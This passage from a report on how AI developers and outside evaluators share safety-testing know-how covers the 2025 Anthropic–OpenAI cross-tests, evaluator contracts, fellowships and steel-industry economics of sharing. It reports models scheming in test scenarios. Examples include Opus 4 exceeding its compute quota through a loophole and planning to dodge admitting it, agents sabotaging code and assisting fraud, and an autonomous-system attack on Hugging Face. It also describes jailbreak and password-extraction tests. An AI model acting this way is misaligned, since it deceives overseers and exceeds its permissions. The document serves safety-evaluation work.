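| Retrieving hidden strings from computers | Yes, until models solve nearly all the tasks or the answers leak | Yes | A team that already tests cybersecurity skills |
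| Automated audit for deception | Partly, since someone has to write new situations | Partly, since people have to check the judge | A team used to reading such transcripts, with some help |
| Expert red teaming for biological harm | No | No | Probably nobody |

When the published material is not quite enough for another team to run a test properly, the developer may be able to publish a little more. For example, borderline answers with the testers' marks and reasons would help with scoring. The developer could also publish its score and transcripts for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A team that scored much lower on the same model would know that something was missing and could check the transcripts to find out what.

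## Passing on tests through shared work

A team that can't run a test properly from documents needs contact with people who already run it. This can range from a single conversation to a year of working side by side. If Wenger is right, closer contact passes on more know-how. But a company also reveals more to a rival's tester through closer contact, so it helps to know how little is enough.

### Conversations between colleagues

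Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment on conversations in a sales company. They wanted to know whether good sellers' techniques did not reach their colleagues because the weaker sellers didn't ask or because the stronger ones had no reason to tell them. Some workers had short, structured meetings with a randomly chosen partner to ask for advice and talk about how they sold. Other pairs had no such meetings but earned a reward if their joint sales rose, so the stronger partner gained by helping. A third group had both.

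Sandvik and colleagues found that the meetings raised average sales by more than 15 per cent and that the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The workers seem to have learned something, since a burst of enthusiasm would probably have faded sooner. Those whose partner was a high performer gained the most, and sharing knowledge narrowed the gap between the best and worst sellers. The reward raised sales only while it was on offer, and adding it to the meetings made little difference. The main obstacle had been getting people to ask. Sandvik told Freeman News, a Tulane University publication, that managers may need to set up these cheap exchanges deliberately.

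Like testers, sales staff have to respond to what the other side does next, and they form habits they may never have described to anyone. But a seller can soon see whether a borrowed technique works, while a tester who gets a low score often can't tell.

All the sellers also had the same employer, so the finding that helpers needed no reward probably holds only where they are free to help. For rival developers, the experiment is more useful for the last step, spreading a test within a company. Once one tester has learned a rival's test, a few weeks of structured meetings could spread it to the rest of her team.

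### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not. It accessed Claude through the public API, the connection that customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

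| OpenAI's test | What the testers did | Main result | Why the comparison is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden password | Tried to trick a model into revealing a password in its instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly | The companies structure a model's instructions differently |
| Conflicting instructions | Replayed conversations that human red teamers had designed to make a model break its instructions | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 | The red teamers had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models |
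| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past refusals) | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models | Scoring errors explained most of the gap |
| Factual questions | Asked about people and general facts without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more errors | Models may do worse when they lack a search tool they normally have |
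| Scheming | Put models in 13 simulated situations with conflicting goals, 100 times each, to see whether they misbehaved and lied about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least | OpenAI had designed almost all the situations to catch its own smaller reasoning models |

The jailbreak test shows how a team can misread an unfamiliar model. A program scored each answer for harm, and OpenAI reported the average safety score for the worst tenth of attempts. This measure is very sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose a model gives 1,200 safe answers and the program wrongly scores 60 of them as completely harmful. The average over all answers is still 0.95 out of 1, but the average over the worst 120 is only 0.5.

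OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the supposed failures and found that the grading program often made mistakes when a model redirected a request to something harmless instead of refusing outright. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell them while complying with anti-discrimination law. The program passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4 for telling the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant. It made such errors with every model, but more often with the two Claude models. Anthropic's testers, who were used to reading Claude's answers, might have noticed the problem sooner.

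Claude's written reasoning was also harder for OpenAI's staff to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning was usually explicit about this, while Opus 4 often deceived people without using words associated with lying. In one simulation, Opus 4 had used a loophole to exceed its computing quota. When confronted, it planned to emphasise the technical details and avoid directly admitting what it had done. A tester who had learned on o3 and searched the reasoning for words like "lie" would have missed this plan.

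OpenAI's testers also knew how to get the best results from their own models. In one test, a model had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept an extra level of instructions, called a developer message. When the testers used one, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. They left developer messages out of the main comparison because Claude had nothing similar. This was fair, but they may not have known other ways to strengthen Claude's instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that differences in access and familiarity made an exact comparison difficult.

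Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models in simulated situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter the user, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse. Since o4-mini had done well on OpenAI's jailbreak test, Anthropic's tests seem to have revealed a weakness that OpenAI's test could not.

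### Swapping results or working together

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly swapped results. Anthropic called the exercise "simultaneous alignment assessments", and OpenAI used its internal tests with minimal adjustments. The teams presumably talked, since OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers for their collaboration, but OpenAI describes each company running its own tests and does not mention either team learning to run the other's.

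The theory of communities of practice would predict that little skill passed between the two companies. OpenAI's list of lessons fits this prediction, because the company learned more about what to test than how to test it. OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's scenarios, on subjects such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, because they went beyond the areas it prioritised. The exercise also led OpenAI to re-examine some of its own tests.

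OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought better shared software and more standard methods would help. This is only weak evidence against the view that moving a test to a new setting is hard, because OpenAI's testers had built or commissioned their tests and only the model was new to them. It would be a better trial of the theory if Anthropic's testers ran OpenAI's tests and OpenAI checked their work.

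The companies came close to another round. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the plan in September 2026. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the companies reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suspects that cross-testing is hard to agree on partly because a rival could use a model's answers to train a cheaper one.

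Even if the companies had signed, these terms would mainly have let them exchange results again. To pass on a test, they would need to have their testers read the same transcripts. A tester from each company could run the test together on an open-weight model, which would expose neither company's unreleased work. They could mark the answers separately and then discuss where they disagreed, which is how annotators in the government institutes' joint exercise found the gaps in their marking guide. The tester who was new to the test could then lead the next run while its inventor watched.

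This would occupy experienced testers, perhaps for weeks, and the inventor would still reveal something about how her company looks for weaknesses. It could also fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the visitor only watched, or if the two always deferred to the inventor's marks, they would agree at the end even though the visitor hadn't learned to judge new cases.

### Outside evaluators as brokers

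Outside evaluators already have much of the contact that rival developers lack. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations that had tested its models. It had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the version it was about to release.

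An evaluator can learn from several developers and also advise them. In October 2025, METR published two reviews five days apart. One covered OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and included METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The other assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's staff had therefore looked closely at how two competitors assess risk, which few employees of either company could do.

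Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to design the 13 scheming scenarios in the 2025 exercise. In a related study of covert behaviour, the two organisations built test environments and found problems in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An evaluator can thus apply a test developed partly at one company to rivals' models, but Google's and Anthropic's own testers may still not know how to run it.

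Contracts limit what evaluators can pass on. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the work. In return, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version it called "railfree". It also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent. Such a guide matters because a badly configured agent may fail at tasks it could otherwise do.

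An agreement like this can stop METR's staff from telling Anthropic what OpenAI's guide recommends, but they will still know how to spot a badly configured agent. In practice, confidential information is hard to separate from general skill, and a cautious evaluator may withhold information it could legally share.

The tests an evaluator can most easily take from one developer to another are its own. OpenAI describes independent testing as work in which outside teams "apply their own methods", so they can use the same methods at the next company. A developer's private test is harder to pass on because the evaluator needs that developer's permission. A developer that wants a test to reach its rivals would do well to build it with an evaluator from the start, or to share it on terms that let the evaluator use and teach it elsewhere.

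Developers may be moving in the opposite direction. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language summary of that report, adds that the companies were considering having staff supervise evaluators and banning evaluators from working for several competing developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but also prevent evaluators from acting as brokers between developers.

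OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable when a finding could help an attacker, and it need not hinder learning much if other developers eventually get the details.

### Independence and access

An evaluator that works closely with developers may lose the distance it needs to criticise them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators while questions remained about the field's science and independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a different complaint from critics, who have attacked some evaluators for their close ties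 to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI.

These doubts affect an evaluator's two roles, helping developers learn a test and judging whether their results are sound, in different ways. Know-how should pass more easily between developers and evaluators whose staff share friends, training and assumptions. But a judge who shares the developers' background is less reassuring, because she may also share their blind spots. It may be better to give each role to a different team.

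Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. An institute without access to the latest models can still share what it learned from earlier ones, but that knowledge becomes less useful with every release.

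Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also cautions that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful results. Access does not guarantee learning either, since an evaluator may have a powerful model to test and still know little about how the developer's own team tests it.

### Working inside another company

In the British Columbia arrangement, a specialist worked with an instructor through two rounds of a course. The closest equivalent would be a secondment, in which one company lends a tester to another for some months. The tester could run the test on one of the host's models with help from the host's staff, then help the staff run it themselves on the next model. Rival developers have obvious reasons to refuse this, so a visitor from an independent organisation would be more acceptable.

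In November 2026, OpenAI announced a scheme in which staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models, training processes and employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). They could publish their findings after OpenAI had removed confidential information. Anthropic had also said it would set up a similar scheme.

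In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the new scheme fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee without prior approval contacts its assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

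These limits resemble those on the apprentice butchers who worked in a supermarket but could not see anyone cut meat. Assessors could read a finished test and its results without hearing a colleague's offhand explanation for distrusting them. Von Arx makes a similar point about employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Unlike the apprentices, though, the assessors are already skilled, and their job is to check OpenAI's safety work rather than learn a trade.

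OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company that has never let outsiders in may reasonably start with narrow access. Whether the scheme passes on any testing skill will depend on how often OpenAI approves those requests and whether assessors are allowed to apply what they learn to work outside OpenAI.

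The scheme also depends on individuals. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company. A replacement can take over his emails but needs time to learn what he understood about each evaluator's needs.

### Testers who change employer

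Hiring gets around many of these limits, because a new employee can see the models, read the transcripts and talk to everyone on her team. Safety researchers have moved between developers since the field began. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, joined Anthropic in 2024.

A researcher's move from one company to another does not prove that a test moved with her. She may change subject, or find that her new colleagues already use the method she knows. Her old employer's confidentiality rules may prevent her from rebuilding a test she helped to invent. And when two companies use similar methods after a move, both may have taken them from the same published paper.

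Suppose a safety-testing expert leaves one AI developer for another. If a test appears at the new company only after she arrives, and includes details her old employer never published, that would be good evidence that she brought it with her. Neither company is likely to publicize this, for legal reasons. It would be easier to find out whether her new colleagues can run the test without her. A developer that hires a rival's expert should have others run the test with her soon, before she becomes the only person who can.

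When a company hires a tester from another developer, it pays her salary, while her old employer loses a tester and perhaps the only person who knew why a test worked. If she teaches nobody at the new company and her old colleagues can't replace her, the hire doesn't increase the number of teams able to run the test. A loan or a joint project would avoid this loss.

### Fellowships

Fellowships introduce newcomers to practitioners before the newcomers settle at one company. Fellows in MATS, a research training programme, and the Anthropic Fellows program do research projects under experienced researchers. This is close to legitimate peripheral participation, since fellows contribute to real papers while someone more skilled can correct them.

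Some projects also involve several organisations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers in test scenarios. The five researchers worked at Anthropic, MATS, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Theorem, and Lynch took part as an Anthropic fellow. The study followed up tests from the previous year, so the researchers had to adapt an existing approach to newer models rather than just rerun it.

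In another project, participants in the Anthropic Fellows program worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, which also develops AI models. Anthropic says they generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, such as two instructions in the document that describes how it should behave. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The project also exposed contradictions and ambiguities in that document.

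This is closer to shared work between developers than the 2025 exchange, because people from both organisations contributed to one study. It was probably also easier to arrange, because the researchers could publish it and nobody needed access to a rival's unreleased model. Fellows may learn a lot about designing tests this way but still have no experience of testing a confidential model days before its release, when staff must decide whether a worrying result should delay it.

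A fellow who later joins another organisation could take these skills with them, but a list of former fellows and their employers would not prove it. These programmes select people who are already able and interested, just as Project NExT attracted mathematicians who may have cared about teaching from the start. A fairer comparison would follow applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one, and give both groups the same unfamiliar model to test.

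The time experts have for supervision is likely to limit how far fellowships can spread a practice. An expert who spends an afternoon going through a fellow's transcripts can't spend it testing the next model, so a programme needs to protect time for supervision when its hosts are busiest.

### Public red-teaming events

Public events can reach more newcomers. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that aims to build a community of practice in AI evaluation, helped run three large ones in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, held online with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models give harmful advice on meals, plan nonsensical journeys or reveal the endings of films.

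The organisers then chose red teamers from the 30 top scorers for a three-day event at a cybersecurity conference. Working in two teams, they attacked office software from four companies, including a system that turned text into video. They also judged how useful a NIST list of AI risks was for planning such attacks. The top scorers moved from simple tasks set by others to testing real products and then to critiquing the NIST list, much as an apprentice tailor moves from hemming to cutting cloth.

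Kennedy and colleagues do not report whether participants became more skilled, so the organisers may have found people who could already red team rather than taught newcomers. They could check by giving participants comparable tasks on the first and last days, and comparing their progress with that of people who only practised alone. Three days at such an event may be enough to learn a few ways around a model's refusals, but hardly enough to learn the patience that Glasgow's physicists picked up from their Russian colleague.

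The third event, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias in nine countries and languages. The participants' knowledge of their own cultures was as valuable as any skill they might have gained, because they could recognise insults and stereotypes that a developer's staff would miss. Know-how therefore also passed from the public to the experts, and Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced data that could help in building new tests.

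The events are probably least useful to a rival company's experienced testers, because the tasks are simple enough for anyone to try. Organisers also can't safely ask hundreds of strangers to search for details of biological weapons. But Kennedy and colleagues observe that most people who can red team on a large scale work for AI developers, so even a modest event can help other organisations find recruits that experienced testers could train.

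### Matching the channel to the know-how

How best to pass on a test depends on what the receiving team lacks. A conversation may be enough if its testers know what to ask, but testers who can't tell a good run from a bad one need to work beside someone who can.

| Channel | Know-how it suits best | What it is likely to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured conversation | Tricks and habits that an expert can describe when asked | Skills she can't describe | A strong experiment, but with sales staff at one company |
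| Testing each other's models and swapping results | Weaknesses in a model and ideas for new scenarios | How to run the other company's tests | The 2025 exercise |
| Running a test together | Marking borderline answers and reading transcripts | How to test the host's secret models | Indirect, from physicists and the institutes' annotators |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator's own tests and those it builds with a developer | Tests a developer keeps private | Individual cases, mainly METR and Apollo Research |
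| Embedded assessor or secondment | How a team makes decisions during real work | Whatever the host does not let the visitor see or use elsewhere | Coaching trials among teachers; little yet among testers |
| Hiring a tester | Elicitation, and the judgement to adapt a test to a new model | Her former employer's confidential material | Records of moves, but hardly any of methods moving |
| Fellowship | Designing and adapting tests | Decisions under pressure before a release | Joint papers, but no fair comparison of skill |
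| Public event | Basic red teaming and local cultural knowledge | Expert judgement about dangerous answers | Numbers of participants and scores, but no measure of learning |

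## When rival companies share know-how and when they withhold it

Developers will run tests together, lend testers and admit visitors only if they are willing to share, and Wenger's theory does not account for what a company gains by keeping a method to itself. In the claims office, a processor who answered a colleague's question lost only a few minutes, but a developer that teaches a rival's testers may lose customers. Economists and management researchers have worked out when a company does better by helping a competitor than by withholding what it knows.

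### Steel engineers who helped their rivals

A minimill makes steel by melting scrap in an electric furnace. By the 1980s, the United States had about 40 minimill companies, many of them direct competitors. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes a study, first published in 1987, of 11 of these companies. Von Hippel chose the four largest, six at random and one that other companies had named as an exception, and interviewed their managers, mostly by telephone.

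Managers at ten of the 11 steel companies said their staff routinely traded know-how with other steel companies, sometimes direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer helped if the information was useful but not vital to his own company, and if the caller seemed able to return the favour one day. Some companies also trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

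The companies kept no accounts of what they shared, but they all expected something in return. Chaparral Steel, whose head readily showed visitors his plant, would not admit people from companies that kept its own staff out. Quanex, the exception, allowed no visits at all. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, which some of them disputed. It also said that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who were secretive too.

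Trading know-how could also be a mistake. One company earned an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a shape that some customers wanted. For comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981. The company kept its method secret for several years. Then its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

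Von Hippel explains when trading know-how is profitable by dividing its value into two parts. R is what a company earns from the know-how even if its trading partner also has it, and ΔR is the extra the company earns while the partner does not. Suppose two companies each have one method that the other lacks, and for each method R is $10 million and ΔR is $4 million. If neither shares, each earns $14 million. If they trade, each has both methods and earns $20 million. If only one shares, it earns $10 million and the other earns $24 million.

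Trading know-how can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by withholding what it knows, although both do better if they trade. Companies that expect to deal with each other many times therefore have a reason to keep trading. But trade pays in the long run only if R, the profit a company earns from a piece of know-how that both have, is greater than ΔR, the extra profit it earns if only it has that piece. If each company had one piece, and R were $10 million and ΔR $15 million, each would earn $25 million by keeping its piece secret and only $20 million by trading.

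The extra profit a firm gains by keeping know-how to itself (ΔR) can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached and started again once it was over. A competent team could have worked out the same things by itself, but not before the deadline. The release of a new AI model probably has a similar effect. Since developers release models every few months, they may have few quiet periods for trading know-how.

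### Who gets an answer

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, asked managers about particular decisions, whereas von Hippel had to rely on their general descriptions of what their companies did. Schrader sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers at American minimills and specialty steel companies and received 294 usable replies. In the previous year, 85 per cent of the respondents had been asked for technical information by someone at another steel company, and 83 per cent had given some.

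Half the questionnaires asked managers to describe the last time they had given another company information, and the other half asked about the last time they had refused. Schrader received 119 descriptions of help and 85 of refusals, and compared them. Managers were more likely to help if they thought it would improve their chance of getting help later, and if the person asking was technically strong. They were also more willing to share information that the other person could easily have found elsewhere, and less willing to help a direct competitor or give away something important to their own company. Even so, the two companies were probably competitors in about 29 per cent of the cases in which managers helped.

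Friendship made no clear difference to the steel managers' decisions about whether to share know-how, although people may find it easier to ask a friend. If testers behave the same way, introducing those from rival companies at conferences may not be enough to get them to share. They may ask each other more questions, but whether they get answers will depend on what each company stands to gain or lose.

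One of Schrader's results is more encouraging for safety tests. He grouped know-how about meeting safety and environmental rules with maintenance and other subjects on which steel companies hardly competed. Managers seemed more willing to share this kind of know-how, though the effect was statistically significant only when he included cases in which missing answers had been estimated. Several managers also told him that know-how trading had increased after new competitors, including foreign ones, entered the market, because they felt they now had to cooperate.

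Both studies cover an industry that improved well-understood machines in small steps. Managers at companies that traded know-how rated their companies as more successful than other managers rated theirs, but successful companies may have more know-how to offer. Steel engineers could also try a piece of advice and see whether the mill ran better. If a safety tester follows a rival's suggestion and her model still scores low, she can't be sure the advice was bad, so it is harder for her to tell whether the rival is trading fairly.

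### Why good ideas stay in small groups

The companies von Hippel studied swapped know-how they already had. Two testers discussing a transcript are more likely to build on each other's ideas, and the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of such conversations between competitors in 2008.

In his model, companies A and B take turns. A starts with an idea, which it can reveal or keep. If A reveals it truthfully, B thinks of an improvement with probability p, which B can then reveal or keep, and so on until one of them runs out of ideas. B cannot think of the improvement without hearing A's idea first. If A invents a false idea, B discovers this only after the conversation ends.

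Each idea lowers the cost of making a product that both companies sell, and each later idea saves a fraction β of what the one before it saved. The companies compete for a share θ of their customers and have the rest to themselves. A company keeps the full saving on the customers it has to itself. On the shared customers, it profits only if its costs are lower than its competitor's, because companies with equal costs cut their prices until neither makes a profit.

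If B's chance of having a good idea did not depend on hearing A's, A would always do better to keep quiet or lie, since the truth would only strengthen a competitor. Honesty can pay because B may return something better. Stein shows that both companies will keep sharing if

pβ ≥ θ

Sharing is easier to sustain when the other side is likely to improve on an idea, when later ideas are still worth having, and when the companies compete for few of the same customers. The condition for sharing is the same at every stage of the conversation because, although later ideas are worth less, a company also gains less by withholding them.

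Suppose the product sells for $100 and costs $100 to make before anyone has an idea. A's first idea saves $10, and β is 0.9, so a second would save $9 and a third $8.10. With p at 0.5, pβ is 0.45. If A reveals its idea, the conversation has a 50 per cent chance of ending there, with a saving of $10, a 25 per cent chance of ending after two ideas, with a saving of $19, and so on. The average saving is $18.18, but A profits from it only on the customers it doesn't share with B. If A keeps its idea to itself, it saves only $10 but makes that profit on every customer.

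| Share of customers they compete for (θ) | A's average profit per customer if it keeps the idea | A's average profit per customer if it shares | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10.00 | 70% of $18.18 = $12.73 | Shares, since 0.45 is more than 0.30 |
| 60% | $10.00 | 40% of $18.18 = $7.27 | Keeps quiet, since 0.45 is less than 0.60 |

Suppose B has finished talking to A and could now talk to a third company, C. B competes with A for 30 per cent of its customers and with C for another 30 per cent. A risked only one idea when it first spoke to B, but B would have to give C everything that went into the latest version, again in the hope of getting one improvement back.

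If A and B came up with only one idea, B makes an average of $7.00 per customer by keeping it from C and can expect $9.73 by sharing it, so B shares it. If they came up with two, B makes $13.30 by keeping them and can expect only $12.75 by sharing, so B keeps both. In one of Stein's own examples, with θ at 10 per cent, companies share their ideas if they have up to six and keep them all if they have seven or more.

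A rough idea can therefore spread through a whole industry, while a well-developed one stays with the few companies that worked on it. If this also holds for AI developers, much of what testers hear from rivals at conferences will be early ideas, and methods that took months to refine will stay with the companies that refined them. Nobody has measured p, β or θ for safety testers. Skilled testers probably improve on one another's ideas often, but the leading developers also sell similar products to many of the same customers, so it is unclear whether they meet the condition.

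### What a rival would gain from each part of a test

Von Hippel's and Stein's work suggests sorting the know-how in a safety test by how much a rival's products would gain from it. The ratings below are estimates, since no study has measured these gains.

| Know-how | Value to a rival's products | Does learning it require shared work? |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in tasks and test computers | Almost none | Rarely |
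| How to mark borderline or dangerous answers | Little | Yes |
| Ideas for situations that might reveal deception | Little | Partly |
| Ways past a model's refusals | Some, since the rival can fix the same weakness | Partly |
| Elicitation | High | Yes |
| Details of training that explain a result | Very high | Sometimes |

Know-how about elicitation is useful for building products as well as for safety testing. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer has to find out why it gives up, which tools it needs and how long to let it run. Someone building a coding agent for paying customers has to answer the same questions. OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex helped METR test the model properly, but a well-configured Codex is also a better product. Developers therefore have more reason to refuse shared work on elicitation than on any other part of a test, even though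 elicitation needs it most because it is the hardest part to write down.

Shared work also makes it harder to limit what a rival learns. An engineer on the telephone can choose which questions to answer, but a visitor who spends a week watching experts elicit a model's abilities may leave with dozens of ideas, including some her hosts didn't know they were giving away. Like B when it considers talking to C, her hosts stand to lose a lot at once and can only hope for an improvement in return.

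This argument is plausible, but it applies to only part of elicitation. Testers also work on tasks that no customer would pay for, and a method for getting a model to reveal all it knows about a pathogen is unlikely to help sell a product. The managers Schrader studied were more willing to share what others could find elsewhere, and users and researchers have already published many general prompting tips. Some methods lose their value when the next model comes out, but the rival then has less time to benefit from them too, so R may fall along with ΔR.

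A developer could estimate the commercial value of its testers' methods by having its product staff try them. If the methods didn't change how well the product handled customers' tasks, a rival would probably gain little from them either. If some did make a large difference, managers would know which part of the test to keep out of a joint project.

Marking answers is a better place to start than elicitation, because it also takes experience but has limited commercial value. Skill at marking might help a rival's model refuse fewer harmless questions, which customers would appreciate, but that's a much smaller advantage than a better coding agent. Two companies could begin by marking the same answers together and share elicitation know-how once they trust each other more.

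### When a rival's failure harms everyone

Developers have more reason to share know-how if a failure at one also hurts the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. A serious attack could harm people anywhere, and every developer could lose customers and face stricter rules. Von Hippel thought that a company could benefit from spreading some kinds of know-how, and gave the example of chemical companies sharing what they knew about the hazards of dioxin.

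Suppose a company could teach a rival to run a test that would lower the chance of a disaster at the rival from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, and that the disaster would cost the first company $2 billion. Teaching the test would then be worth $20 million a year to the first company, even if the rival gave nothing in return. The company would gain by sharing the know-how if exclusive use of it were worth $5 million a year, but not if it were worth $50 million.

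The company that teaches bears the whole burden, while much of the benefit goes to other developers and the public, so each may wait for another to go first. A company may also gain customers when a rival has a minor failure, so only the risk of the worst failures gives it a strong reason to help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale, in which developers increasingly agree that AI progress may need to slow down, but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. Sharing a test is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so developers should find it easier to agree on.

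The largest developers appear to see a common interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he compared this to the airline industry, where competitors also help each other on safety. His remarks were about cooperation in general, so they don't show that any testers had taught one another their methods.

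Smaller companies may not benefit when larger rivals share know-how. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three developers were exploring a joint body, and that the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had recently accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Von Hippel expected some companies to trade know-how within a club and withhold it from everyone else. Even without a club, the steel engineers preferred partners who could return the favour. A developer with poor safety tests has little to offer, so it may be left out even though it needs the most help.

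AI developers can share know-how more easily with outside evaluators than with rivals, because evaluators sell no competing models and need offer only their work in return. Von Hippel found that electric and gas utilities, which don't compete because they serve different regions, seemed to share know-how extensively. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was giving evaluators lasting access to its safety practices. Anthropic would be much less likely to offer OpenAI the same access.

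An evaluator may still pass what it learns from one developer to a rival. Steel companies seem to have had a rule for this. Managers told Schrader that someone who received information from another company was not supposed to give it to a third, but could tell the third company whom to ask. An evaluator could similarly tell a developer that a competitor has solved the same problem, without revealing the solution. If its contract with the competitor made the existence of the work confidential, the evaluator would need permission to say even that.

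### Other reasons for silence

Companies sometimes keep a test secret for reasons that have little to do with a rival's products, such as embarrassment. Ren and colleagues note that bad red-teaming results can damage a company's reputation, which gives it a strong incentive not to disclose them. One of their interviewees described a team that had generated false reports of weather disasters. The managers first thought the reports might work as promotion on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks.

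A company would mainly be embarrassed by its test results, so it might be willing to share the method without them. But a rival has more reason to adopt a test that has already found something serious. The company could instead demonstrate the test on another organisation's open-weight model, although it would then have to leave out the cases its own testers learned most from.

Contracts can also prevent a tester from sharing what she knows, even when she and her manager would like to help. They may cover customer information, a testing partner's data or work that an outside expert did in confidence. Von Hippel thought informal trading worked well partly because only secrecy protected the know-how, so the engineer who received it could use it without fear of a lawsuit. It also took little effort, because engineers could decide for themselves within general guidelines without asking a lawyer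 about every question. If testers have to wait weeks for approval, they will probably stop asking for small pieces of advice, the kind competitors are most willing to give.

Contracts can also make sharing easier. Specialists in the oil and chemical industries told von Hippel that their companies sometimes licensed or sold know-how because it was too valuable to trade informally. A developer could likewise charge a rival to learn an elicitation method, or limit what the rival may use the method for. But a promise to use a skill only for safety would be hard to enforce, because a tester can't forget what she has learned when she next helps the product team.

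Some tests contain material that would help an attacker, such as answers about biological weapons or a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The danger is a much weaker reason to withhold this material from a rival's testers than from the public, if the company can check who the testers are and how they will store it. People who work in computer security often publish general advice and share the details only within smaller groups they trust. Dangerous material may therefore make direct contact between developers more important, since they cannot safely publish it.

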